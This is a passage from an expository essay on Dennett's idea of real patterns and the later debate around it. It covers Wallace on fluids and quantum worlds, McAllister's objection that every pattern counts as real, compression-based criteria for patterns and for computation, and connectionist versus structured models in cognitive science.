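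Someone who prefers composition identifies the fluid with all the molecules taken together. Most people would probably say this, and it works well for mass, because the mass of the fluid in a region is the sum of the masses of the molecules there. Wallace objects that physicists don't use this identification when they derive the fluid equations. In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to some of the broadest, smoothest components of the particle distribution. A scatter of points in empty space is also a different sort of thing from a smooth continuum. The problem gets worse at smaller scales. Wallace calls the statement that a proton consists of three quarks something between a forgivable simplification and "a story we tell children", because quarks are themselves disturbances in a field.

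Instrumentalists avoid these difficulties by saying that there are really only molecules and that "fluid" is a convenient word. Wallace replies that the same reasoning applies to molecules, which are not fundamental either. Even the Standard Model, the best theory of the quantum fields beneath them, is an approximation to something that physicists can only guess at. If whatever depends on a deeper level is just a convenience, then so is every entity in every confirmed theory. Scientists, their instruments and their language would also be fictions, and probably space and time.

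This is a strong argument against anyone whose only reason for doubting that fluids are real is that molecules fix everything about them. Such a person could accept the consequence that only the bottom level exists, whatever it turns out to be. But then molecules would be as fictional as water, so they could no longer say that the water is *really* molecules, and nobody could say in any detail what the fiction is about. The argument does not apply to Toon, who accepts that tables are real and whose doubts about beliefs concern the inner writing that ordinary talk about them seems to involve.

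Having ruled out those three options, Wallace says that the fluid is a pattern in what the molecules do. A pattern can be smooth even if it is made up of scattered points. It can also be a thing even if what underlies it is a property, as light is a travelling disturbance in the electromagnetic field. Physicists describe the vibrations in a crystal as a gas of particles called phonons, and they talk about phonons as confidently as about atoms. Wallace thinks this is their normal practice, and that they introduce new objects freely as long as these belong to a useful theory that connects with lower-level physics.

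### Worlds as patterns

Wallace first used the criterion in a much more controversial area, the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of several states at once, and the theory's basic equation implies that this spreads to whatever the system interacts with. If a particle in a combination of two states controls whether a flask releases anaesthetic next to a cat, the cat ends up in a combination of asleep and awake. Hugh Everett proposed in 1956 that physicists should accept this result and apply the theory to the whole universe.

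Decoherence, which happens when a system interacts with its surroundings, then keeps the two parts from affecting each other. Collisions with air molecules cause it in a grain of dust 10⁻⁵ centimetres across in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Each part then behaves almost exactly like an ordinary world with one cat in it. Wallace concludes that each is a pattern that a very useful theory describes, so by Dennett's criterion there are two real worlds.

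Mulder objects that this use of the criterion assumes more than it appears to. Mathematically, one can also split the combined state into other parts, such as the sum and the difference of the two cat states, which do not resemble cats. Decoherence does make the split into cats special, but Mulder denies that a special description is automatically a more real one. He compares decoherence with the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which picks out one state of motion as special without making that point of view the true one.

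According to Mulder, the criterion fills the gap with philosophical commitments that Wallace leaves largely unstated. One is that a mathematical match between two theories is enough, without definitions linking their concepts. Another is that usefulness can decide which patterns count as real. The third is a form of realism about structure, on which anything that behaves like a classical object at large scales is one. Mulder calls this the classical stance, after the intentional stance. He does not try to show that the commitments are false, but he wants them taken into account in judging the theory.

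That seems a fair demand, because the case for the worlds depends on the criterion much more than the case for water does. People had plenty of evidence for water from many kinds of measurement before anyone derived the fluid equations, but there is no such separate evidence for the other cat. Wallace can reply that all the evidence for quantum mechanics is evidence for what the theory contains, but we need the criterion to determine whether it contains worlds.

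### What does the word "real" add?

Wallace returned to the criterion in his chapter for *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), edited by Tyler Millhouse, Steve Petersen and Ross, which Penguin describes as the first book on the topic. He still thought the criterion was on the right lines, but no longer thought it was enough.

The word "real" is hard to define here. It cannot just mean that the pattern exists, because sorting patterns into real and mere ones already assumes that both kinds exist. Nor can it mean that treating some patterns as real is useful, because a scientist who uses the good patterns without calling them real will do exactly the same work. One could adopt a rule that a fluid exists if and only if the molecules are arranged in the right way and it is worthwhile to speak of a fluid, but if the rule is only a policy about words, it is instrumentalism again.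 Ladyman and Ross replace "worthwhile" with a more objective criterion, compressibility from a physically possible perspective. Wallace then asks how anyone could learn that their rule is true, or settle a dispute with someone who prefers a slightly different one.

He thinks the puzzle comes from treating a scientific theory as a set of sentences about objects. In physics, the theory is a piece of mathematics, and any description of it in words goes further than the mathematics does. For example, one can treat a fluid's density as basic and get mass by adding it up over a region, or treat mass as basic and define density as the ratio of mass to volume as the volume shrinks towards zero. A philosopher who puts the theory into formal logic has to choose, but every calculation comes out the same either way, and fluid dynamicists care only about which is more convenient. Similarly, one can describe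 the electromagnetic field as a thing that fills space or as a set of properties of points in space.

Wallace calls such a description in words a "predicate precisification". He thinks such descriptions are valuable for teaching and guiding research, but he does not think that one of them must be the true one, with the mathematics as a blurred version of it. For Wallace, working out what objects there are is therefore the secondary activity of finding the most helpful way to put a successful mathematical theory into words.

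In the case of the box, the mathematics of the molecules contains, to a good approximation, the mathematics of a fluid. This is a discovery that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. The most natural way to put the mathematics of the fluid into words is to describe parts of a fluid with densities and temperatures, and this is partly a matter of convenience. Together these make it true that there is a fluid in the box at large scales, just as the corresponding facts make it true that there are molecules at small scales. Wallace sees no further question about how the fluid and the molecules are related. He is happy to say that the fluid is "sorta" made up of molecules, and refers anyone who wants more precision to the equations.

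A fictionalist about fluids needs a literal description to contrast with the pretence, but none is left if talk of molecules has the same standing as talk of fluids. On this account, "exists" means less than some people want it to, and Wallace himself calls the account somewhat deflationary. It does not answer a critic who accepts all the physics and still asks whether the fluid is *really* there, but it gives the critic a reason to stop asking.

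In that respect Wallace stays close to Dennett, who had said that his view was clearer than the labels "realism" and "instrumentalism". Wallace also keeps the idea that higher-level things are patterns in lower-level ones. For Dennett, the objective part of the account was the fact that a shorter description of the data exists. Wallace replaces this with a relation between two theories, which is available only where there are two theories. He also drops the distinction between abstract things like centres of gravity and concrete ones like electrons, which Dennett relied on in the 1980s. Wallace counts electrons as patterns too, and ends his chapter by saying that "it's real patterns all the way down".

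### Back to beliefs

Wallace is cautious about taking this back to psychology, where Dennett began. Most theories outside physics are not purely mathematical, and words are part of the theories, not just a helpful gloss on them. He gives two reasons for this difference. Physicists study simpler systems, and nothing in their field is nearly as complicated as a bacterium, let alone a mind. Language also evolved for dealing with things centimetres to kilometres across that last from milliseconds to decades, so it fits biology and psychology much better than quantum fields.

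Still, he suggests that some questions in these sciences may arise only because words draw sharp boundaries, such as whether viruses are alive or whether wolves and dogs are the same species. Biologists can understand the facts without answering either question. Dennett had said much the same about whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

Wallace says plainly that people have beliefs, a conclusion he says he reaches by "throwing caution to the wind". He argues that the theory that treats people as rational agents describes their behaviour fairly reliably and is most helpfully stated in terms of beliefs and desires, so beliefs exist at the scales where the theory works. If beliefs did not really exist because something deeper underlies them, atoms would not exist either, for the same reason.

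The comparison with atoms removes one bad reason for doubting beliefs, but the rest of the argument applies less well to them. In the box, the part that does not depend on convenience is a derivation that physicists have largely completed. Nobody has derived the intentional stance from a theory of the brain. Wallace accepts that this matters, because he says that the lower-level mechanisms had better explain why the stance works, and why it can fail in people with brain damage or on LSD. Engel's complaint that Dennett never said how the level of beliefs relates to the levels below it therefore applies to Wallace's version too. Talk of beliefs also cannot be secondary to a mathematical theory of belief, since the theory consists of that talk. Until someone shows how the levels are connected, the case for beliefs rests mainly on how well the intentional stance predicts what people do.

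## 2010 to 2026: The objection that too many patterns count as real

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross, and Wallace all hold that only some patterns are real, and each offers a way to identify them. James McAllister, a philosopher of science at Leiden University, argues that no test can do this, so anyone who accepts one pattern as real has to accept them all.

McAllister first used the argument against the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward. In 1988 they had argued that theories explain stable phenomena, such as the melting point of lead, and not individual thermometer readings, which vary slightly. On their view, patterns in the readings are evidence of phenomena. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), McAllister objected that they could not say which patterns are evidence of phenomena. In *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?* (2009),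 he concluded that the world contains every possible structure, and he defended the same claim in *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010). In his 2026 chapter, he uses the argument against Dennett and against Ladyman and Ross.

### Any pattern plus a remainder

McAllister treats a data set as a list of numbers and a pattern as a second list that one can subtract from it. He calls the remainder noise. Suppose an instrument gives the readings 3, 5, 4, 6, 7. In each row of this table, the pattern and the noise add up to those readings.

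| Pattern | Values | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A steadily rising line | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| The digits of π | 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 0, 4, 0, 5, 2 |
| One hundred every time | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | −97, −95, −96, −94, −93 |

Any other list of five numbers would work as well. In this sense every data set contains every possible pattern, and the patterns differ only in how simple they are and how much of the data they leave unexplained.

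Scientists make good use of this freedom. Oceanographers explain the sea's twenty-kilometre bulge at the equator by the Earth's rotation. They also study why the sea is 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, a difference a hundred thousand times smaller. They look for its causes in things like tides, winds and water density.

A pattern can therefore be real even if subtracting it leaves a large remainder, or one that contains other patterns. In 2009 McAllister gave the example of the "hockey stick", the rise in global temperature that human changes to the atmosphere caused in the twentieth century. The rise is tiny compared with the daily swing in temperature, and subtracting it leaves the daily, seasonal and El Niño variations. Woodward had suggested that a pattern is evidence of a phenomenon only if its noise is randomly distributed, a condition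 the hockey stick would fail.

### Projectability and economy

McAllister sets two rules for any test of which patterns are real. The test may not assume that the world has a particular structure, because it is meant to find out what structures there are. It also may not depend on anyone's choices, such as a decision to count only patterns with less than 10 per cent noise.

The rule against assumptions is quite strict. Woodward pointed out that scientists already know a good deal when they look at new data. For example, if an element's melting point depends only on its atomic number, they should look for a flat line in a graph of lead's melting temperatures. McAllister replied that the evidence for this assumption is another flat line, which someone picked out of earlier data, so the same question arises about that data.

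On McAllister's definition, a pattern is projectable if it fits new data with no more noise than it had in the old. Suppose the instrument's next five readings are 8, 10, 9, 11, 12. The rising line continues with 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and misses by 0.4 on average, as before. The digits of π continue with 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, and their average miss grows from 2.2 to 5.4. McAllister thinks a pattern's projectability is worth knowing but denies that it makes the line any more real. The digits of π are in the new readings too, with more noise, and anyone who calls them unreal has to decide how much noise is too much. He adds that the order of discovery shouldn't matter, because a single data set of all the observations ever made would contain every pattern, regardless of which ones scientists had predicted in advance.

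Oddly, "one hundred every time" passes his definition, because it missed the first five readings by 95 on average and the next five by only 90. Dennett's gamblers used a better standard: whether a pattern helps them do better than chance. Anyone who bet on 100 would lose every time. Chance is also a much less arbitrary threshold than 10 per cent. With black and white dots, for instance, a useless pattern is right half the time. For other data, someone has to choose a naive guess for comparison, such as the average of the readings so far, but few reasonable choices would let "one hundred every time" pass.

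McAllister argues against economy of description as a test of whether a pattern is real. He imagines a real pattern P, which has a cause, and a bogus pattern Q, which has none. At first, P gives the shorter description of an experiment's data. McAllister then keeps P's cause the same and changes everything else that affects the measurements until Q gives the shorter description, so the test picks out the bogus pattern. He concludes that the test depends on noise that has nothing to do with the pattern.

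Dennett had planned a short reply to every chapter of the 2026 collection but died before he could write them, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview with the co-editor Tyler Millhouse. He could have accepted all of this story except the word "bogus". His test concerns whether a pattern is in certain data. If a printer makes bars ten dots wide and someone overprints them with heavy bars fifteen dots wide, the wide bars are only in the second picture, so the test should give a different answer for each picture. Q also now has a cause, because someone rearranged the experiment to favour it.

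The word "bogus" comes from Dennett, but he used it for abstract objects that serve no purpose, such as the centre of his lost socks, not for patterns without a cause.

### How many patterns pass Dennett's test?

Dennett's test excludes nearly all the patterns that McAllister's arithmetic allows. A pattern passes only if stating it and its corrections takes fewer bits than the bit map. A frame of 900 dots filled in by coin tosses is a pattern in McAllister's sense, but it takes about 900 bits to state, so it cannot shorten the description of anything its own size. By the counting argument given earlier, fewer than one in a thousand possible patterns of that size can be stated in under 890 bits.

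McAllister thinks measurements are typically very irregular and stay about as irregular when one subtracts a simple pattern from them. If subtracting a pattern never saved any bits, no pattern would pass Dennett's test. But Suñé and Martínez, responding to an earlier paper of his, point out that data can include photographs and sound recordings, which ordinary software compresses without losing any information.

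Even so, far too many patterns pass. The five black bars with 10 per cent noise need about 470 bits with their errors corrected. If twenty dots of the clean bars are changed at random and the result is treated as a new pattern, it takes about 135 extra bits to say which dots changed and about 49 more to correct the additional errors. The total is about 660 bits, which is still low enough for the altered bars to count as a real pattern by Dennett's wording. The twenty dots can be chosen in more than 10⁴⁰ ways, and each choice gives another pattern that passes.

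McAllister is right that Dennett's account is too generous, though not that it is powerless. Dennett would not have minded some of the extra patterns, because he rejected the rule that observers' interests may play no part and thought the choice among real patterns could be "up to the observer". But nobody is interested in bars with twenty random mistakes, and it would be better to have a reason for excluding them that did not depend on our lack of interest.

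### Does every pattern have a cause?

McAllister's question also differs from Dennett's, since Dennett asked whether data contain a regularity that someone could exploit, whereas McAllister asks whether a pattern is a trace of something in the world. Dennett deliberately separated these questions in his answer to Fodor, when he produced bars without any instruction to draw them. McAllister's question matters more for Ladyman and Ross, who want real patterns to reveal the structure of the world.

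His own answer is that every pattern has a cause. He argues that the world produces the whole of every measurement, so something in the world must produce each part, or the whole would be undetermined. This step seems wrong. The last reading in the table, 7, equals 100 minus 93, but it does not follow that something produced a 100 and something else took 93 away. Whatever fixed the reading at 7 fixed it completely, and anyone can split a 7 into two numbers afterwards. The oceanographers' patterns are different because the Earth could stop rotating while its mass stayed unevenly distributed, and the sea would then lose one pattern and keep the other.

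McAllister has some good evidence that scientists underrate noise. Astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere leaves in it. In 2005 R. Elizabeth Griffin used these records to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were studying radio signals reflected from satellites when they found radiation left over from the early universe, which was noise for their original purpose. These cases show that data set aside as noise often contain further patterns, but they are poor evidence that a list of random digits is a real pattern. The ozone lines stood out because they fall at the same wavelengths whichever star the light comes from, so they would pass Dennett's test.

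In 2009 McAllister went further and argued that distinct patterns are evidence of distinct structures, since people can tell structures apart only by their patterns. He called such a world "radically polymorphous". He denied that this was relativism, because on his view all the structures are there for all observers. He also said he would not quarrel with the conclusion that a world with every possible symmetry has no structure at all. This is a serious concession, because calling a pattern real would then tell people nothing about the world. The 2026 chapter leaves open how many structures there are, though McAllister still favours one for every pattern.

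### Robust patterns

The philosopher Katherine Brading accepts McAllister's arithmetic but denies that it settles much. Under Newton's first law, a body with no force on it moves uniformly in a straight line. In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, Brading points out that one can choose any body, declare its motion uniform, and invent forces to explain why everything else moves as it does. The law still isn't empty, because one way of choosing leaves only a few simple forces between bodies, and the world might have been such that no choice did. In the same way, every pattern fits the data, but only some are robust, meaning that scientists can reproduce them with the same procedure and reach them by other methods.

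Brading concedes some circularity here, because scientists use what they already know to decide which procedures to trust, but she thinks McAllister has to show that it is worse than the circularity in Newton's case. She also concedes that different patterns are robust in different contexts and for different purposes, so robustness does not show that the world has a single correct description. She seems to concede the right amount, because her view keeps all the oceanographers' patterns and still gives a reason to dismiss the digits of π.

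Brading's argument also helps Ladyman and Ross. Their definition rules out a pattern if a "physically possible device" could work out the same data from a simpler real pattern. McAllister objects that this phrase relies on current physics, which breaks his rule against assuming any particular structure. Ladyman and Ross could answer that they never meant to determine what exists without using science. If Brading is right, using physics in this way is not viciously circular.

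McAllister also objects that their definition leaves only one real pattern in any set of data, for no better reason than convenience. Oceanographers would have to keep one pattern in the height of the sea and give up the others. Suñé and Martínez examined the same definition and found almost the opposite fault, that it counts nearly every pattern as real. They seem to be right about the wording, because a simpler pattern disqualifies a more complicated one only if it can reproduce all the data. Neither the ellipsoid nor the hills and valleys can do that for the height of the sea, so neither disqualifies the other.

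### Patterns with useless parts

To show the problem, Suñé and Martínez invent a data set. They join three random strings of 200 megabytes each, A1, A2 and A3, into a 600-megabyte string A. The data consist of A written out twice, 1,200 megabytes in all. Since A is random, no program much shorter than 600 megabytes can print the data. They also make a string Q by adding 200 megabytes of fresh random digits to A1.

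| Pattern | Its length | Length of the program needed to print the data from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 MB | 54 bytes |
| A1 | 200 MB | About 400 MB |
| Q, which is A1 plus random digits | 400 MB | About 400 MB |

A researcher who discovered that A1 occurs twice would have learned something valuable about the data, so that pattern should count as real. Q shouldn't, because half of it has nothing to do with the data. But on their reading of Ladyman and Ross, only a shorter pattern that can reproduce all the data could rule Q out. No string much shorter than 600 megabytes can do that, so nothing rules out Q or any other mixture of information and junk below that length.

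One might simply prefer the shorter of any two patterns, but that would be a mistake. Half of A2 is shorter than A1, yet the two describe different parts of the data, and a researcher would want both. The rule has to compare the information in the patterns as well as their lengths. Suñé and Martínez write K(D|P) for the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when it can consult P. They then call Q dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

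K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

A pattern Q is dispensable if someone who already has a simpler pattern P gains nothing from Q. With A1 as P, the program needs about 400 megabytes with or without Q, and A1 is half as long as Q, so Q is dispensable. A1 is not dispensable, because it is random and nothing shorter could contain everything in it. On this definition, a pattern is real if it is informative and not dispensable for at least one data set.

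The same rule removes the 10⁴⁰ versions of the black bars with random mistakes. The plain bars are simpler, and the versions with mistakes give no further information about the frame.

The repair removes junk but does not make the list of real patterns short. Any long stretch of A, wherever it starts and ends, qualifies for the same reason as A1. A string as long as A has about 10¹⁹ stretches, although it is unclear whether very short ones meet the definition. Nearly all of them overlap, and someone who has A needs none of the others. The rule keeps them because only something simpler can make a pattern dispensable, and A is longer than they are. Suñé and Martínez wanted to include only the patterns that a complete reconstruction requires, and comparing patterns in pairs does not quite achieve this.

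They also point out that anyone can make any random string real by writing it twice and calling the result data. Definitions of this kind are interesting only if the data are genuine, meaning that they come from actual research. These definitions don't specify what makes data genuine, which McAllister would certainly ask. Most scientists would probably find this easier to answer than his original question, because they can check how someone obtained the data without knowing in advance what patterns to expect.

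### A rock that plays chess

The examples so far began with data, such as rows of dots or lists of readings. With beliefs and computer programs, someone first has to interpret a physical thing. The chess computer in the Game of Life contains moves only under a scheme that matches gliders to symbols, and with a loose enough scheme, someone could find chess almost anywhere. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued roughly that any physical object can be interpreted as running any simple program.

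Suppose a rock warms steadily in the morning sun while a chess program plays against itself for a million steps. The rock is a little warmer at each step, so it is never in the same state twice. Someone could then list the rock's state at each step next to the program's state at the same step, and under that pairing the rock has played a game of chess.

Dennett's test does not clearly exclude treating a rock as a chess player by using a list that assigns a chess move to each of its states. If the data are the moves on the list, the chess program is an excellent short description of them. Predictions from the intentional stance also come true, since the rock will always be in whatever state the list matches to the best move. Dennett could reply, as he did about the lectern, that nobody learns anything about the rock from this interpretation. He could also insist on including the list in the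 description, which would then save nothing, because the list has to record the rock's million states one by one. This would be a sensible way to apply the test, but he does not say in his 1991 paper that the length of the interpretation counts.

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), Tyler Millhouse treats a computational interpretation of a physical system as two mappings. One maps the system's states to the program's states, and the other maps the program's inputs to things that people can do to the system. The interpretation must also hold for cases that never occur. If a game-playing program would have answered a different opening move differently, the same must be true of the physical system. Millhouse then ranks rival interpretations by the length of the shortest program that computes them.

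The rock's list fails because it covers only one game. An interpreter could instead scratch the opponent's moves on the rock, read the scratches, run a chess program on them and announce the result as the rock's state. This works for every possible game, but the interpretation now contains an entire chess program, and the rock is only a notepad. Someone interpreting a real chess computer doesn't need to know chess strategy, only which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, and where to find the symbols. The figures below are invented to illustrate the scale of the difference.

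| Interpretation | What it has to contain | Length in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock, by a list | A million program states of 1,000 bits each | 1,000,000,000 |
| Rock, by reading scratches | A chess program and a way to read the scratches | About 1,010,000 |
| Chess computer | A rule for reading its memory | About 10,000 |

In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse extended the idea from computation to patterns in general. The Santa Fe Institute, where he was then a postdoctoral fellow, summarises his proposal as saying that the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. In an explanation quoted by Geometry Matters, he says good interpretations are short because the physical states they group together resemble one another and differ from the states in other groups. For example, the voltages that count as 1 are all high. The rock's temperatures at steps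 17, 403 and 9,871 may all count as "rook takes queen", but they have nothing else in common.

Millhouse's own example of a spurious pattern is a dead salmon. Researchers scanned its brain and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into scans. The salmon is a weaker illustration than the rock, because its signal would presumably disappear on a second scan and so fail the test of prediction as well.

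Millhouse's criterion gives more definite answers than Dennett wanted. When two people interpret the same device as different Turing machines, Dennett thought no fact decided between them. Millhouse has a reason to prefer one interpretation if it takes far fewer bits than the other. The same is true of the robots Ruth and Sally, provided that the interpreter looks inside them.

### Which language measures the length?

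The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Millhouse has to choose a reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. Someone who wanted to show that the rock plays chess could choose a machine with a built-in command that reads scratches and plays chess. On that machine, the scratch interpretation would take a few bits, fewer than the ordinary interpretation of the chess computer.

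As with Dennett's test, two languages can disagree about an interpretation by no more than the length of a translator between them. If a translator between two ordinary languages took 100,000 bits, they could disagree by up to that much. The rock is worse by about a million bits, so it loses in both. The language with the built-in command escapes this limit only because its translator has to include the chess program. The interpreter has moved that program into the language, where it isn't counted.

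The choice of language matters more in close cases. If two interpretations of a computer chip differ in length by 500 bits, one ordinary language may favour the first and another the second. Collecting more data helps with a long series of measurements but not here, because the rule for reading a chip stays the same length however long one watches the chip.

Preferring a small reference machine helps, because a machine with chess built in will not be small. But this preference is still a human choice, which McAllister's rule forbids. His rule looks too strict here, because people cannot state a length in bits without choosing some language. The choice of language can also change that length only up to a limit that anyone can calculate, whereas a bare preference for low noise has no such limit.

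*Computation in Context* (2024) responds to the rock example by accepting that computation depends more on observers. It holds that a system runs a program only relative to a labelling scheme, a particular way of regarding the system as a computer. There can still be good reasons to use one scheme rather than another, and once the scheme is fixed, whether the system runs the program is no longer trivial. This is closer to Dennett's attitude than Millhouse's ranking is, but it relies more on the reasons for choosing a scheme. An obvious candidate for such a reason is that the scheme gives a shorter interpretation.

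Millhouse's criterion can also be used to measure something Dennett had described only informally, the excuses a bad interpreter makes when interpreting Ella. When she shoots herself, for example, the interpreter says she didn't believe the gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, a fantasy she had for some further reason. Each excuse makes the interpretation longer and covers only one case. Brown and Jones make no such excuses, and if their readings of Ella are about the same length, the criterion gives no reason to choose between them.

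## 2010 to 2026: Emergence in cognitive science

In the late 1970s, Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program had criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. But nothing stored in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett called the habit an emergent property, in an innocent sense of the word.

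Cognitive scientists often make claims like the designer's, such as that children follow a rule for the past tense or that people arrange animals in a family tree. For each claim, it helps to ask what the pattern is, what it is a pattern in, and whether anything in the underlying mechanism corresponds to it. Dennett's 1991 paper offers a way to answer the first two and leaves the third to scientists.

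### Where the queen's habit comes from

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked the third question about the chess program. He agreed that people often and usefully describe a machine as having information that it doesn't represent anywhere. But he had doubts about a theory that lets them do this without asking how the description relates to what the machine does represent. He worked through several ways this habit could arise.

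Cummins put one case aside as boring, where the machine writes the goal down while it is running. Its program might contain the rule "in such-and-such a situation, bring out your highest-rated piece". If that situation usually comes up early, the machine will keep forming the goal of bringing out its queen, although no rule in the program is about moving the queen early.

Information can also lie in the order in which a machine does things. Cummins imagines a fault-finding system that checks the capacitors in a circuit only after it has checked the power supply. While it is checking capacitors, the system has the information that the power supply is working, even if it has stored no record of this. A chess machine might consider its least valuable pieces first and go on to more valuable ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If it rates moves by how aggressive they are, it will find few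 acceptable moves in the opening, when aggression is difficult, and will consider the queen too soon.

The information can also lie partly outside the machine. Cummins gives the example of directions to his house that say "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They lead to the right place, but nobody could work out the address from them without following them through the streets. Similarly, a chess machine might have tactics for controlling the centre of the board that good opponents can exploit, so that only its queen can save its knights. In that case, Cummins says, getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

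Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". This isn't quite the case Dennett described, but Cummins thinks that even here the machine doesn't believe it should deploy its queen. It executes the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Cummins thinks the programmer had the belief, and that the machine would need a representation it could reason from, and that could be tested against evidence, to have the belief too.

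| Source of the habit | Does the running machine represent it? | When the habit should stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goal formed during play | Yes | When some other piece has the highest rating |
| The order in which it considers moves | No | When the designer makes aggression count for less in the opening |
| The replies of good opponents | No | Against opponents who leave the knights alone |
| A line in the program | No, it only executes the line | When someone deletes the line |

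The habit passes Dennett's test in all four cases. If the queen comes out early in 90 of 100 games, recording which games those were takes about 47 bits with an efficient code, compared with 100 bits without one. But the cases differ in what the pattern belongs to. If the habit depends on good opponents, it belongs to games between the machine and such players, not to the machine alone, and a tournament against beginners would show this.

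Saying that the machine "thinks" needs more support than saying it has a habit. "It brings its queen out early" predicts the same moves as "it thinks it should bring its queen out early", and Dennett said of the lectern that attributing a belief is idle if it adds nothing to what everyone already knows. Attributing the belief would add something if the belief combined with others, for instance if the machine gave up early queen moves after losing several queens, or avoided exchanges that would delay bringing the queen out. Without such effects, the example is better evidence of a real pattern in play than of a real belief.

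### A past tense without a stored rule

Most English verbs form their past tense by adding "-ed", and children apply this pattern to verbs they have never heard before. The obvious explanation is that they have learned a rule. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered an alternative, using a connectionist network. It consists of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, which excite or inhibit one another through connections of varying strength. The network learns by slightly adjusting those strengths, and no part of it contains an explicit rule.

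Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the sound of a verb's past tense from the sound of the verb. They trained it for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. Soon after the new verbs were added, the network began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, and then gradually recovered. Children also go through a phase of saying things like "comed". On 86 rarer verbs that were not in its training, the network produced about 92 per cent of the sound features correctly for the regular verbs and 84 per cent for the irregular ones.

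The result "touched off a firestorm of critical reaction", McClelland wrote in *Emergence in Cognitive Science* (2010). The most detailed criticism came from Steven Pinker and Alan Prince in 1988. They pointed out that the network got about a third of the new regular verbs wrong when judged on whole words instead of sound features, producing "membled" for "mail", for example. They also traced the child-like phase of errors to the training schedule. Irregular verbs made up 80 per cent of the first ten verbs but only 20 per cent of the full 420, and Pinker and Prince found no such sudden change in children's vocabularies. Since the network took in only sounds, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense. It could also learn rules that no human language has, such as saying each word backwards.

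These were faults of one small network from 1986. McClelland replies that they came from details of how he and Rumelhart built it, not from the basic idea, and that improved versions have dealt with most of them. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network that got nearly all unseen regular verbs right. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues compared that network's choices for invented verbs with people's. Its agreement with people varied from one training run to the next, and overall it matched their choices less well than an older rule-based model did. The argument has since become less heated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionist techniques are now so common that few people still call themselves connectionists. Present-day language models, which are very large networks, inflect ordinary English verbs without difficulty.

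The "-ed" pattern is still real, because it exists in English verbs regardless of what is in anyone's head. Suppose it takes 20 bits to spell out a past tense that no rule predicts. Listing all 420 past tenses in the network's training set would then take 8,400 bits. Someone using the rule would need perhaps 100 bits to state it, about 303 to identify the 84 irregular verbs, and 1,680 to list their past tenses, or about 2,080 in total.

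The calculation also shows that the rule misses some of the pattern. "Kept", "slept" and "wept" resemble one another, so a description that groups them is shorter than one that lists them separately. McClelland makes the same point about the mind. He thinks forms such as "kept" and "said" are only slight reductions of the regular past tense, and that people's behaviour shows these forms benefit from being nearly regular, which a sharp division between rule and exceptions would miss.

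Researchers still disagree about whether speakers also have a separate rule-using mechanism. A condition that destroyed the regular past tense but spared irregular verbs would be good evidence for one. In the early 1990s Pinker thought that a genetic language disorder in one family came close to this, but according to McClelland the evidence has not held up. If it had, researchers would have had to give up the emergent explanation of the rule, but they could have kept the pattern, which would fail only if it stopped helping to predict the past tenses of new verbs.

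### Start with the units or with the structure?

Two groups of cognitive scientists set out the larger disagreement in companion articles in 2010. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) start from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying the mind. The top level states what problem the mind is solving and what a good solution would be, the middle level describes the steps by which the mind reaches a solution, and the bottom level describes how the brain carries out those steps. Griffiths and colleagues recommend beginning at the top. They treat learning as a problem of probability because most of what people learn goes beyond their evidence. The learner weighs hypotheses by how plausible they were beforehand and how well they fit the data. These hypotheses can have any form, including trees, maps and grammars.

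Griffiths and colleagues' main example is an experiment in which people learned that a few animals, such as horses, cows and dolphins, have some property and then judged how likely all mammals were to have it. In one model, people mentally arrange animals in a branching tree, in which close relatives share properties. In another, they place animals on a two-dimensional map by similarity. The tree model predicted people's answers better, but the map model did better when the items were American cities and the property was a type of Native American artefact. They conclude that people use different structures for different subjects, and that a researcher who starts from a single kind of network would have trouble discovering this.

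McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, start from simple units and compare the mind to an anthill. An anthill may have a complicated system of passages rising 7.5 metres, but no ant has a plan of it. Ants respond to gases that build up in the nest by carrying grains of dirt outside, and the structure is a by-product. They regard the trees, rules and concepts of the other approach as abstractions that have "no real basis in the actual processes" behind thought and language. Even the units of language are a matter of degree. "Softly" contains almost no "t" sound while "swiftly" contains more, and "memory" has more than two syllables but fewer than three.

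In the clearest case in their article, explaining babies' behavior by their beliefs seems to work badly. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under a lid on the baby's right, and the baby finds it each time. Then, with the baby watching, the experimenter hides it under a second lid on the left. After a short delay, babies of eight to ten months reach to the right again, while older ones reach to the left. Jean Piaget's explanation was that the younger babies do not yet believe that objects exist independently of their own actions.

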